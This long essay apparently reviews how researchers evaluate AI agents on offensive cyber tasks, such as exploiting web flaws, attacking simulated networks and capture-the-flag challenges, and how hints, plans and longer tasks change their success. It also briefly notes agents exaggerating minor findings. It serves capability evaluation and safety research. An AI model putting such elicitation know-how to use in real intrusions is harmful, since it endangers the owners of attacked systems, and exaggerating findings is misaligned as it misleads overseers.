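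A hint can help even an agent that already has the knowledge. Against one service, GPT-5.5 failed on one attempt with a ready-made attack tool, then succeeded on another by writing its own. It clearly knew the better approach but didn't choose it reliably, so a hint towards it would probably have raised its success rate.

The flat result for the map may also understate its value. Directions to a distant machine are of little use to an agent that can't break into the nearest one, but they may become valuable once it can. Testing this would require giving agents the list of weaknesses without the map, but each level includes the hints below it, so agents that had the list always had the map too.

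### Hints that shorten the search

The jump at level 1 on the web tasks shows that knowing the page helps, but not that the agent would otherwise have been unable to find it. Telling the agent the location gives it a fact but also saves it the steps of a search, and it could have been failing at those steps.

A hint that removes 69 steps doubles the chance of success for an agent that completes each step with 99% reliability. GPT-5.5's score doubled, and 69 steps is less than half of the steps it was allowed for each application. A limit on length could therefore explain the whole increase, even if the agent can do everything the attack requires. Both knowledge and length would then limit the agent, as with task D in the previous section.

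The fall in success with depth fits this reading. Success drops from 35% to 11% over four further interactions, a loss of about a quarter of the remaining successes at each one. But deeper flaws may also be harder to exploit. Breaking down the level 1 gain by depth would help separate these explanations. If the hint works by saving search, it should multiply success most for the deepest flaws. Much of the gap should remain, even when the agent knows the page, if those flaws are harder to exploit.

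The step limit adds to the effect. Each application has about seven flaws on average, and the agent has to look for all of them within the same 150 steps. A list of pages frees steps for the attacks. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 28 minutes without hints and 26 with the list, so it seems to have used most of the time it saved on other work.

The list also shows which flaws earn credit. Agents sometimes found real flaws that weren't on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. Liu and colleagues left these out of the main score. As in *CyberGym*, this means that scores on the bottom rung understate how well the agents did.

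### Failure with the full hint

Even at level 2, which gave the page and type of each web flaw, GPT-5.5 failed on two-thirds of them. These failures can be attributed to execution only if the hint contained everything the agent needed to know, and even the most detailed hint in a series often doesn't. Zhang and colleagues used full bug reports as their most detailed hint, but when they reproduced the attacks themselves, they found that the reports often left out steps.

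García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, studied how agents fail when they have a good description. They ran small models that fit on a single graphics card 360 times across ten *CyberGym* tasks at level 1. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model named the right function and the right cause. Success depended on turning that understanding into a file that triggered the flaw.

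For one task, much of the difference was due to a single byte in the marker that opens every file of the required format. If the marker was wrong, the program rejected the file before reaching the flaw.

| Marker in the agent's files | Runs | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the start | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong at first, corrected later | 7 | 3 |
| Never correct | 13 | 0 |

In one run, the agent submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong byte. In another, it noticed the mistake on its 28th file, corrected it, and succeeded at once.

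An evaluator who assumed that the description covered all the necessary knowledge would have called those 13 failures execution errors. With a further rung that added one line about the marker, several of those runs might have succeeded. But the models had the program's source code and could examine their own files, so they could find the fact themselves, and in some runs they did. Four runs failed even with the correct marker from the start, so the marker wasn't the only obstacle.

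The experimenter can check whether the top rung is complete by giving the same hint to a skilled person or a stronger agent. If they can't finish the task from it either, the agent's failure is only weak evidence of a problem with execution. Finer scoring can also help show what the agent is missing. *ExploitBench* (2026) starts the agent with a known flaw and scores 16 marks of progress, from reaching the vulnerable code to taking full control. An agent that always stops at the same mark may be missing one technique, and the experimenter can write the next hint to supply it.

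### Controls for the hint itself

Besides supplying the missing fact, a hint adds text to the prompt and can confirm that there is something to find. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, the level 0 web prompt describes a site that may contain any number of flaws. The level 1 prompt lists each flaw, so an agent that knows there are seven might keep looking after finding three.

The equal-length control text from the previous section should therefore also copy the hint's format and give the number of flaws, but nothing useful about them. The rest of the text could describe flaws in unrelated software. If this control raises success as much as the real hint does, the missing fact wasn't the cause. None of the ladders above includes such a control.

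The experimenter can also separate the effect of knowing the location from that of knowing the technique by testing the agent with neither, the location alone, the technique alone, and both. The web ladder in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* comes close to this design, but it never gives the type of flaw without the page. *BountyBench* gives the class of weakness without a location.

However, telling the agent the class of weakness gives it a fact about the target more than a technique. The agent probably knows the possible classes already, so naming one lets it stop trying the others but doesn't explain how the weakness works. A general lesson on how to exploit several classes of weakness, with examples from other applications, would test technique better. The agent would still have to find the flaw and work out which part of the lesson applied. If its success rose, it probably lacked the technique.

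Finally, the experimenter has to check that the agent used the hint. Scoring rules can partly ensure this. Liu and colleagues gave credit for a web flaw only if the attack succeeded on the listed page, a rule that would have excluded AutoGPT's entry through the payroll system's login form. The experimenter can also check the logs to see whether the agent opened the page named in the hint, and how soon. If the agent never opened it, its failure is not evidence that the fact was useless.

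It is safer to compare all the runs that received the hint with all those that didn't, and to report separately how many agents acted on it. Agents may ignore hints more often on the hardest tasks, in which case dropping the runs where they did so would make the hint look more effective than it was.

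## Giving the agent a plan or step-by-step guidance

A fact describes the target, while a plan orders the steps and marks the subgoals. For example, "The company wiki holds credentials for the code repository" is a fact, and "Break into the wiki, look for credentials there, then try them on the code repository" is a plan. The plan also reveals the fact, so an agent that succeeds with it may only have needed the fact. To check this, an experimenter can give the agent the same facts as an unordered list in a separate group of runs. If the list helps as much as the plan, the agent didn't need the steps ordered for it.

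Some plans contain no facts about the target. For example, agents that repair software are often told to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and check the fix, whatever the bug is. If a plan this general raises an agent's success rate, the agent probably already knew enough but was organising its work badly.

### What guidance does for the agent

Different forms of guidance can relieve the agent of different jobs: planning, recall (bringing the right technique to mind), search (finding where to apply it) and tracking progress (knowing what is done and what comes next).

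| Guidance | Recall | Planning | Search | Tracking progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full expert plan at the start | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Subtasks revealed one at a time | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Narrower scope | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Live hints from an expert | As needed | As needed | As needed | As needed |

Tracking progress is the function of a plan most closely tied to a limit on task length. An experimenter can isolate it by giving the agent the whole plan at the start of some runs and the same plan one stage at a time in others. If the agent does better with the staged plan, it was probably losing track of where it was in the whole plan.

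Another way to test this is to repeat the plan during the run. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran four models on software repairs under eight versions of the standard plan, in 21,120 runs. When the scaffold inserted the plan again every five steps, agents departed from it less and solved more tasks. They'd had the plan from the first step, so the extra successes can't have come from new knowledge.

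### A rough plan and partial code

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (2025) describes a test in which models attacked two simulated networks, an online retailer's and a smaller one with two machines, under three conditions. In the first, the models had just the goal and access to a starting machine. In the second, they also had a rough plan that named the relevant parts of the network and their order. In the third, they had partial code for the solution.

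In OpenAI's tests, no model completed either attack in any of 12 attempts, whether unaided or with the plan. When given the code, o3 and o4-mini completed both attacks fairly reliably on a single attempt.

The plan did not change the number of complete attacks. But OpenAI also recorded milestones, and on the retailer's network the plan took both models much further. They then got stuck where the attacker has to make the web server run commands. Planning and search had held them back earlier in the attack, but something else stopped them here. The code got them past this stage, but it both supplied a technique and did part of the work. A fourth condition, with a written explanation of the technique and no code, would help show which they needed.

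On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every milestone unaided and failed only at exploiting the final flaw, so a plan could add little. Because some older models didn't always read the code properly, their failures are weak evidence of whether the code would have been enough.

### Cybench: subtasks in sequence

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tested step-by-step guidance on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the agent must retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The models it tested are long out of date, and Claude Mythos Preview's 32-step attack on a corporate network is far beyond anything they managed. Their scores are useful here for what they show about the method.

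Zhang, Perry and colleagues split each task into a series of questions, such as which file contains the login details, with the flag always as the last answer. They report three scores:

- The unguided score is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the flag from the task description alone.
- The subtask-guided score is the share in which it finds the flag after working through the questions.
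- The subtask score is the average share of questions it answers correctly, including the last.

These are the results for a single attempt at each task:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
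| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

With guidance, GPT-4o solved seven tasks instead of five, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six instead of seven. Across all eight models, successes rose from 31 to 35 out of 320 attempts. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also solved seven tasks without guidance when it had three attempts at each instead of one.

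Results from three attempts vary less than results from one. Zhang, Perry and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts at each task with each of four scaffolds, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and scaffold and lowered it in none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop with guidance on single attempts was therefore probably noise.

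However, the two conditions also differed in their step budgets. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided agent had five for each subtask. The 40 tasks contain 171 subtasks, or about 4.3 each, so a guided agent had about 21 steps per task on average, but only five for the last subtask. A task that needed ten uninterrupted steps at the end would therefore suit the unguided agent better.

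Memory also differed. At each step, the model saw only its opening instructions and its last three responses with their results. It could copy a plan and a list of past commands from one response to the next, but it lost the original output of older commands. Each new subtask put a current goal back in the model's context. Guidance may have helped partly by making up for this short memory, and a scaffold with a longer memory might have given that part of the benefit without guidance.

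The questions also revealed facts. In one example, GPT-4o named the wrong file when asked where a flaw was. The next question included the right file name, and GPT-4o went on to find the flag. Its success doesn't show that it could have completed every stage if someone had told it only their order.

The subtask score has a different problem: it depends on how readily a model submits an answer. OpenAI o1-preview answered 78% of the questions and GPT-4o answered 49%, but about 60% of each model's answers were right. Most of the gap between their subtask scores therefore came from questions that GPT-4o left unanswered.

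### The hardest Cybench task

Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, GPT-4o solved one that had taken people an estimated 52 minutes, based on a competition announcement. That task was public before GPT-4o's training cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a scaffold with an interactive terminal, solved one that had taken people just over two hours.

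The hardest task took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, and no model solved it, even when the subtasks named a technique to use. The solution needed several cryptographic insights, and the named technique supplied only one of them, so the models may have failed because they lacked the others rather than because they executed poorly.

A published unguided run on the same task failed because the agent never managed to connect to the server that hosted the task. With the interactive terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did connect. A run that ends before the agent reaches the problem provides no evidence about the agent's skill at cryptography or its endurance.

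### Narrowing the scope

Irregular, an AI security lab, and Wiz, a cloud security company, tested what happens when an agent has to choose its own target. In mid-to-late 2025, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten challenges modelled on real break-ins, which Irregular describes in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*.

In the directed condition, the agent received the address of one website and had to find the flag there. All three models solved the same nine challenges. The expected cost of a success, including failed runs, was under $1 for six of the nine and between $1 and $10 for the other three, where agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs.

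In the broad-scope condition, the agents received the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to find flaws anywhere on it. They often found several flags in a single run, but they no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

The lack of a clear sign of success can't easily explain this drop, because both conditions used flags. Irregular did find that agents without flags tended to exaggerate minor findings. But in the broad condition, flags still showed an agent when it had broken into a site, even if they didn't show how many sites remained.

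Length is a weaker explanation than it seems, because breaking into one site doesn't depend on having broken into another. A broad run contains more work, but its chain of dependent steps is hardly longer. Still, a long run fills the model's context with material from other sites, which could make its later work worse.

Irregular's explanation is that the agents chose targets poorly. They jumped between subdomains, tested surface-level problems and often dropped promising leads, while a human tester narrowed the search when something looked interesting.

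An experimenter could test this by keeping all the sites in one run but fixing their order and giving each site the same budget as in the directed condition. If success recovers, the agent was choosing badly. If it stays low, and gets worse for sites later in the order, the length of the run is a more likely cause. Shuffling the order between runs would keep the hardest sites from always coming last.

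The one challenge that no agent solved required finding leaked credentials in the public history of the company's code, outside the website. The agents kept attacking the site directly. Irregular attributes this to a lack of creativity, but the directed prompt may have contributed by pointing them at the website. Adding "check public sources" to the prompt would show whether the agents needed anything more than the idea.

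Guidance that limits an agent's search to the wrong places can be worse than no guidance. While investigating a real security incident, Irregular and Wiz gave an agent a few web directories from an initial scan (three in Irregular's account, about five in Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*). The agent made around 500 tool calls in an hour, kept to those directories and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a wider scan and found the exposed page in about five minutes. The comparison was uneven because the investigator had watched the agent fail and used a list of possible directories almost six times as long. There was also no run without the starting directories, so the agent might have failed anyway.

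### Live hints from an expert

An expert watching the run can wait to help until the agent needs it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI does this with capture-the-flag tasks. Between steps, the scaffold normally sends a standard message telling the agent to continue using its own judgment, but in these sessions an expert can send a hint instead. AISI learns from this roughly how close the agent is to solving the task, though Ghanem calls the result qualitative.

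An experimenter could measure how much an expert helps the agent by counting the expert's hints and recording when each one was given. Each hint could also be put into one of five classes: a fact about the target, a technique, the next step, a correction, or a reminder of something the agent already found.

Suppose two agents each need 20 hints over ten runs. For one agent, 18 of the hints explain the same two techniques at the same two stages. For the other, 15 are reminders about credentials it had already found, and most of them come late in the runs. Comparing only the totals would hide that the first agent lacks knowledge, while the second forgets what it has learned.

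The count is only useful if experts follow the same rules. An expert who knows the solution may step in before the agent can recover, so the expert could wait until the agent has gone ten steps without progress, then give the smallest hint that might help. A second expert should classify the hints without knowing which result the experimenter expects. In some runs, the agent should receive only the standard message instead of a hint, to check whether it would have recovered anyway. In a stricter version, the expert can only choose among actions that the agent proposes.

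The experimenter can then put all the facts and techniques from the hints into the opening prompt and run the task again without the expert. If the agent now succeeds, it had been missing knowledge. If it still fails, much of the expert's help probably came from the reminders and corrections.

### Scoring the plan apart from the run

All of these designs infer how well an agent plans from what happens when someone helps it. An experimenter can also ask the agent for its plan and score it directly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4,209 cases in 22 fields, none built around hazardous tasks. In some cases the model writes a complete plan before acting, and in others it sees part of a run and chooses the next one to three actions. Another model judges whether the plan would work, grades it from 0 to 1, and marks six types of error, such as breaking a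 constraint or misusing a tool.

Models differed most on complete plans. GPT-5 wrote correct complete plans in 74.5% of cases, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 chose correct next actions in 77.4% of cases, compared with 57.6% for GPT-4o. A model like GPT-4o could therefore look competent at each step and still have no workable plan for reaching the goal.

When a run fails despite a good plan, execution is the likely cause. A failed run with a bad plan is less informative, because the agent might have failed to carry out a good one too. Some agents repair a bad plan as they go and succeed, so a low plan score doesn't prove that planning is what limits the agent.

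Sun and colleagues also tested whether better plans led to better runs, using 200 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. Each model acted with no plan, with its own plan, and with its own plan as it had revised it after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. ToolSandbox scores how closely a run matches a reference run, as a percentage, and τ²-bench gives an average reward.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Own plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, before and after revision |
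|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5%, 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5%, 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5%, 92.0% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0%, 65.5% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5%, 62.5% |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0%, 83.5% |

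The revised plans led to better runs in all six cases, but the plans improved far more than the runs did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of correct plans nearly doubled while the reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Execution may have become the main obstacle once the plans were sound. The plan scores may also overstate the improvement, since the critic used the benchmark's own list of errors and the models revised their plans to fix those errors.

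### Controls for a supplied plan

An agent may benefit from having a written plan, whoever wrote it. To measure this, the experimenter can ask the agent for a plan and start a new run with that plan in the prompt, in the same format as the expert's. In the table above, agents scored higher with their own plan than with none in five of six cases. An experimenter who compared only the expert's plan with no plan would have credited that gain to the expert. *Cybench* also reports that agents did worse when they couldn't write down their plans, reflections and past commands. Counting the best of three attempts, GPT-4o solved five tasks instead of seven, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six instead of seven.

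Giving the agent a plan from another model tests whether the help has to come from a person. If a stronger model's plan is enough, poor planning was holding the agent back, and anyone with access to both models could fix that. The revised plans in the experiment by Sun and colleagues partly test this. Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct complete plans 71.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the best of the three models it criticised, so its comments may have given them knowledge they lacked.

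The experimenter should also try a wrong plan that matches the right one in length and detail. If the wrong plan makes no difference, the agent is probably ignoring plans, so the right plan's failure to help doesn't rule out a planning problem. If success drops below the level with no plan, the agent is following the plan it's given. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, and that even sensible extra stages could lower success if they clashed with the way the model usually worked.

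Agents also drift away from plans they have accepted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, classed 11.5% of reports as departures from the expected or agreed course and only 1.8% as unexpected plans. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues measure this drift by scoring how many of the plan's stages appear in the run, whether they come in the right order, and whether the agent adds stages of its own. An agent that finds and fixes a bug but never reproduces it or checks the fix has covered half of the standard plan. A low score doesn't always indicate a fault, because an agent may have good reason to depart from a bad plan.

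Finally, runs with and without the plan need equal total budgets and the same number of attempts. Runs with the same number of steps may still use different numbers of tokens. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agents on question-answering tasks: those that wrote a full plan first and revised it only when necessary, and those that planned one step at a time. Both did equally well, but the agents with a full plan used only a third to a half as many tokens. Under a tight token limit, a supplied plan could therefore raise success just by leaving the agent more tokens to finish the task. Rerunning both conditions with a much larger limit would show how much of the gain remains.

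## Making a task longer without making it harder

If task length limits an agent, its success rate should fall when a task gets longer and nothing else changes. Benchmarks rarely contain pairs of tasks that differ only in length, so evaluators tend to compare short tasks with long ones on different subjects.

*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated phone apps and counted the steps a person needs for each. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 59% of the tasks needing up to 5 steps, 54% of those needing 6 to 10, and 28% of those needing 11 or more.

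The drop to 28% is weaker evidence of a limit on length than it appears. The agent failed 41% of even the shortest tasks, and its success rate fell by less than five points on tasks of 6 to 10 steps. If every step carried the same risk, doubling the length would have cut success from 59% to about 35%. The cap of 50 steps per run may also have lowered success most on the longest tasks, since Feng and colleagues found that many failed runs took far more actions than necessary or used up their budget.

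Longer tasks tend to require more knowledge, because people usually lengthen a task by adding new things to do. Suppose an agent never fails a routine step, but one step in every 20 requires a fact that it works out only half the time. Its success rate halves every 20 steps. An agent that knows everything but completes each step with 96.6% reliability would produce the same curve of success rate against task length, so an evaluator can't tell the two agents apart from the curve alone.

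Human completion time also fails to separate length from difficulty. A clerk might spend four hours copying 240 records at a minute each, while a cryptographer might spend four hours thinking of a trick that takes ten minutes to apply. On METR's scale, both are four-hour tasks. An agent could fail the copying because it loses its place, or the cryptography because it lacks the insight, and its time horizon would be the same either way. The time horizon can still be a good measure of how hard a task an agent can do, but it doesn't show why the agent fails harder ones.

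Counting an agent's own steps isn't much better. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 tasks across 32 applications, such as email, calendars and online shops. It uses the number of turns Claude 4 Sonnet took, 26.8 on average, as a rough measure of complexity. This count is a realised horizon, so it goes up whenever the agent repeats a failed command.

Li and colleagues also point out that a task can get harder while its instructions stay nearly the same. For example, working in a folder with one useful file is easier than working in one with a mix of ten useful and useless files. An experimenter who lengthens a task therefore has to keep the amount of clutter fixed too.

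### Comparing tasks of the same kind

Some of these differences disappear if the evaluator compares only tasks of the same kind. In *InteractiveWorld*, an AI assistant sees what a simulated person sees and tells them what to do. The 120 tasks fall into six families of 20. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 85% of the tasks that depend on a single decision, but only 20% of those that require step-by-step guidance. Pooling the families would confuse the effect of length with that of task type, so the researchers ranked tasks from shortest to longest within each family. The decline with length described earlier is therefore among tasks of the same kind.

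With a perfect assistant, the simulated person completed every task, so the tasks were possible and the failures came from the assistants' guidance.

But tasks in the same family can still differ greatly. One guidance task is to dry a wet towel and a boot with suitable equipment. Another is to clear a kitchen, cut and cook two vegetables, put them on a plate and deliver it. The cooking task takes more steps, but it also involves more kinds of action and stricter rules about their order, so the fall in success could come from any of these three differences.

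Depending on the model, the researchers traced 70% to 86% of first errors to misreading the scene or losing track of what had changed. We would expect an assistant to lose track if task length were the limit, but it can misread a scene at any step. When the researchers let three models write notes to themselves, scores rose by one to three tasks out of 20 in the task families that depend most on memory, such as finding lost objects. Results were mixed in the other families.

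### Four ways to lengthen a task

An experimenter can control length more directly by starting from one task and making longer versions of it.

| Method | What gets longer | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known step | The run and its history | The information the agent has to carry forward |
| Chain independent tasks | The list of jobs | The knowledge each new job requires |
| Insert dependent steps | The chain of steps that rest on one another | The kinds of step and the knowledge they require |
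| Pad the history | The text the agent has read | How distracting that text is |

Repeating a step the agent already knows how to do comes closest to making a task longer without making it harder. However, an agent with programming tools may write a short script that does all the repetitions at once, so an 80-step task might take only five steps. The experimenter can prevent this by making each step depend on reading a differently worded message.

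A chain of independent tasks needs a baseline success rate. An agent that completes each of four tasks 90% of the time should complete all four in about 66% of runs, even if combining them makes none of them harder. Only a score below 66% suggests that the longer run has made the agent less reliable. Even then, the tasks aren't dependent steps, because a mistake in one needn't affect the next.

Inserting steps that depend on earlier ones makes the task a true chain, but the new steps may require something the agent doesn't know. Using only the kinds of steps already in the short version would avoid this.

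Padding adds text without adding work, so it isolates the effect of a long history. But it can be a poor imitation of a real history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the text that ruined the running count was less relevant to the task than an agent's own record of its work usually would be. A real history also contains the agent's mistakes, which matter a great deal.

### A task with the knowledge and plan supplied

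Sinha and colleagues designed a repeated-step test that requires almost nothing except execution. The model gets the knowledge it needs from a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan is also supplied, as one word per turn. The model looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "river" (40) and the second is "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and then 25.

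They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would complete 15 turns without an error in 86% of runs. Qwen3-32B's share of error-free runs fell to 50% by then, so its accuracy must have averaged about 95.5% or less per turn. A first-step score near 100% therefore shows that a model has the knowledge to do the step, but it's a poor predictor of how long the model can keep doing it.

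Larger models lasted much longer, although the task required the same knowledge of every model. If a larger model does better on a hazardous task, an evaluator shouldn't assume that it does so because it knows more.

Even in this test, the steps aren't quite identical. The total of 15 such numbers usually has three digits, so later additions are slightly harder than the first. An experimenter could measure this effect by testing single additions that start from larger totals.

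### How past errors cause new ones

The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong.

The models might get worse because the text in front of them grows, whatever it contains, or because they see their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The amount of text was about the same in every version, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

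Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because the text was longer. The drop was smaller for larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues added more errors to the history, accuracy fell further, even in those three models. They call this further drop self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

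Self-conditioning can also make a knowledge gap look like a limit on length. An agent that lacks a fact early on may fill its record with failed guesses, then start making mistakes on later steps that it normally does well. Supplying the fact at the start could prevent many of those mistakes. In the two-by-two experiment described earlier, the fact would then help more in the long version, which has more routine steps where such mistakes could occur. *R* would therefore fall below 1.

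By contrast, when Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which makes them reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is absent from the history. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

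Hiding most of the history also helped models that didn't reason first. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next turn. It wouldn't work for an agent that needs a password it found 50 steps ago. Asking models to check their earlier work helped less. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made new mistakes while checking.

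### What thinking changes about length

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the largest number they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. With it, the strongest models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
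|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the simple horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. That rate can't be assumed to hold for an agent attacking a network, because the agent would work over many turns and the number of turns itself affects performance. Qwen3-32B did worse when the same number of additions was spread over many simple turns. Gemma3-12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn.

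Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using a published collection of failed agent runs annotated with what went wrong. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

These estimates rest on notes that describe agents repeating their mistakes, but an agent may repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to correct it. The agent that submitted 243 files with the same wrong byte would fit that description, although a one-line hint might have let it succeed. Sinha and colleagues accept that individual steps in tasks like these are hard to judge objectively, which is a good reason to use an artificial task where every correct answer is known.

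### Lengthening realistic tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks that look more like real work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on over 700 tasks. They measure a task's length by its required horizon. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a required horizon of eight actions.

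Depth extension lengthens a task by inserting steps that even an ideal agent can't skip. Each level of extension typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one, such as stacking some cubes and then lining up a sphere, and adds any checks needed to make sure the later work hasn't disturbed the earlier work.

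In all four settings, success changed little or declined gradually over the first few levels and then dropped sharply, though the drop came at different points:

| Setting | Where success fell | Recommended way to lengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Collapsed after very few levels | Breadth |
| Simulated robots | Fell steeply with even small extensions | Breadth |
| Operating systems | Held at a moderate level until later | Depth |
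| Databases | Held at a moderate level until later | Depth |

Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute these differences to the settings themselves. But they recommend breadth extension only for the two settings where success fell early, and a level of breadth adds far more work than a level of depth. Three tasks the size of the headphone purchase need at least 24 actions, while two extra levels of permission checks add only two to four. Comparing the settings at equal numbers of required actions would show how much of the difference remains.

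The inserted steps also require knowledge that the original task did not. A permission check requires the agent to know how file ownership works and what to do if the check fails. A database filter requires it to find the right column and understand what the values mean. An agent able to sustain a longer task could still fail at the first new check.

To keep the comparison fair, Wang, Bai and colleagues include every task from one level in the next and add longer ones. This keeps the short tasks constant, but any fall in success still comes from the added tasks, which may differ in more than length. Testing each inserted step separately would show whether the agent could do it.

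Wang, Bai and colleagues also argue that the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer, with planning and memory problems becoming dominant. They use seven labels for failures: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, false assumptions, planning errors, forgetting a constraint, building on earlier mistakes, and running out of memory. Their main chart breaks the failures down by setting, not by task length, so it doesn't show how large the shift is.

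Some of the shift is also built into the labels, because the last three are described as rare in short tasks. An agent can hardly run out of memory in five steps, for example. Planning errors are harder to interpret, because a longer task requires a more complicated plan. If an agent fails because it has no workable plan, giving it a written one might help more than improving its endurance.

A language model assigned the labels. On 40 failed runs, its labels agreed with a human expert's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed less with each other, at 0.61. The model may have learned how one expert applies the labels without resolving the cases where experts disagree.

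### Long output with simple steps

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg varied length, difficulty and layout separately in *Staying on Task* (September 2026). In their test, Long-Transduction, a model receives a long list of records and must produce a transformed copy of each one. The model might have to work out sums, sort short lists of identifiers, look up words in a dictionary, or rearrange a table. The longest documents contain about 65,000 tokens of input and require almost as much output.

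Difficulty depends on how much work each record requires, such as adding 2 numbers or 16. For most tasks the layout also varies, with records numbered and in order, numbered but shuffled, or unnumbered.

Seven open-weight models completed the full set of 1,440 documents. On average, the share of correct records fell by 62.8% between the shortest documents and the longest. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but dropped from 91% to 55%. Falcon-H1 dropped from 72% to 4%.

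The models became less accurate per record as the documents grew, which is stronger evidence of a length effect than a falling rate of complete success would be. Each record is a separate job, and the score is the share of jobs done correctly, so a model with a constant error rate would score the same on short and long documents.

However, the unnumbered layout exaggerates the fall. If a model skips one line, the scoring program compares every later line with the wrong answer. Willette and colleagues designed it that way to test whether models can keep their place, but in a long document a single slip can cause thousands of records to be marked wrong, which doesn't happen with the numbered layouts.

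Length and difficulty also rise together in one version of the table task. At the easiest setting, the shortest tables use 2 adjectives and 2 nouns, while the longest use 16 of each, so the model has more to look up as well as more to write.

The effect of length depended heavily on the kind of step. In the longest documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash still got 96% of the sums right, but only 26% of the table entries. A single overall horizon would hide this difference, and a hazardous task may depend on whichever kind of step the model handles worst.

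Willette and colleagues also distinguished losing one's place from forgetting how to do the work. In the sorting task, they checked whether each output was a properly sorted list, even if it contained the wrong identifiers. Models passed this check much more often than they gave the right answer. They could still sort but were no longer reading the right line. An evaluator could score an attack the same way by recording when an agent uses a suitable technique on the wrong machine.

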